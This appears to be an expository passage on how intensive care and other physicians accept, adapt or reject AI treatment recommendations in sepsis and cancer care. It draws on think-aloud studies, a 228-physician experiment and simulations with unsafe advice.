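A treatment plan has several parts, and doctors may accept one and reject another. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from real records. They treated the first without AI. For each of the others, they saw a recommendation from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, first alone, then with a SHAP chart, and finally with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose cases where the AI disagreed with what clinicians usually do.

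Clinicians made the same choice as the AI for both drugs about 42% of the time with each display, compared with 33% when they didn't see its advice. There were only 24 decisions with each display, so the difference is about two decisions. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart, but again they did not agree with it more often. Because the displays always appeared in the same order, clinicians' growing familiarity with the system could also have raised its ratings.

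The recordings of their reasoning revealed more than the agreement rate. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| How they used the AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Never let it affect a decision | 7 |
| Accepted some parts of its advice and changed or rejected others | 12 |
| Either followed it fully or ignored it, depending on the case | 3 |
| Accepted at least part of its advice every time | 2 |

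The largest group did what the paper calls negotiating. One clinician decided to follow a recommendation to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with the recommended vasopressor dose but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A researcher who compared only that clinician's immediate prescription with the AI's would record a disagreement about vasopressors, although the clinician disagreed only about timing.

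Even clinicians in the group that never followed the AI sometimes considered its advice. One said a recommendation had made her think more about vasopressors than she otherwise would have, but she kept to her plan. Her response shift was zero, although the advice had affected her thinking and confidence.

Advice may also move a doctor to a choice that is neither her original one nor the AI's. In the ear study, clinicians switched to a third diagnosis in 14 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's. Sivaraman and colleagues saw hints of something similar. Clinicians agreed with the usual decision of senior physicians 63% of the time without AI and 50% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. When clinicians with AI departed from that decision, they seldom matched the AI's advice in full.

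A much larger experiment provides better evidence that doctors can benefit from advice without copying it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 sepsis patients had received. The recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians a set of complex cases, with one of three kinds of advice.

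| Source of the decisions | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians with a simple recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians with a less prescriptive kind of advice | 42.9% |
| Always following the simple recommendation | 31.8% |

Physicians with a simple recommendation did better than either the AI or physicians working alone. Copying the AI on a random share of cases can't explain this, because it would have produced a score between 31.8% and 47.1%. The physicians must have been selective about what they accepted, or the recommendation must have prompted them to find a better treatment themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues report that physicians selectively adapted the recommendations.

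Physicians given one kind of less prescriptive advice made significantly worse decisions than those given a simple recommendation. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for physicians' own judgment and so protect them from the AI's mistakes. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes one less prescriptive display, which summarises how often clinicians took each action in similar cases without showing the patients' outcomes. A clear proposal may be easier to check and correct than a set of statistics, though the experiment does not show that this explains the worse decisions.

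Sivaraman and colleagues obtained the 47.1% figure by having each physician treat one randomly chosen case without AI. This makes the comparison fairer than one between different groups of doctors. These percentages all depend on the researchers' definition of an optimal treatment, and experts often disagree about complex sepsis cases.

### What a simulation leaves out

Doctors usually revisit their treatment decisions. A doctor might give some fluid, watch the patient's blood pressure for an hour and then decide whether to follow the rest of the AI's advice. The simulations recorded only one decision per patient, so a doctor who followed part of a recommendation may have rejected the rest or may have been waiting to see whether it was needed. Eleven of the 24 clinicians who thought aloud said they would want to examine the patient further, for example with an ultrasound scan, before choosing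 a treatment.

The Imperial College experiments also asked doctors to do something unusual, which was to choose an exact dose rate. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. Doctors who seldom choose an exact rate may have no firm figure in mind, so they may move more easily towards a rate recommended by the AI than towards a recommended target.

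The physicians had only one patient to consider and no deadline. On a busy ward, they might check the AI's advice less carefully or ignore it. They also knew that researchers were observing how they responded to an AI, and they received unsafe advice twice in six cases. People who have used a reliable system for months may be less alert when it makes a dangerous mistake.

Colleagues can change a decision too. In one unsafe case for each physician, the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation, but the nurse talked them into accepting it. The nurse was the only colleague present, whereas a real team would have included others who might have argued against the AI.

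Groups of specialists often choose cancer treatments together. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review, estimates that AI changes about 15% of their treatment recommendations. In one study it covers, most changes came when the AI recommended chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer patients whom the specialists had planned only to monitor. Some of those patients may have needed the chemotherapy, but others may have faced its side effects for no benefit. According to the review, no prospective trial has yet measured whether the good changes outweigh the bad.
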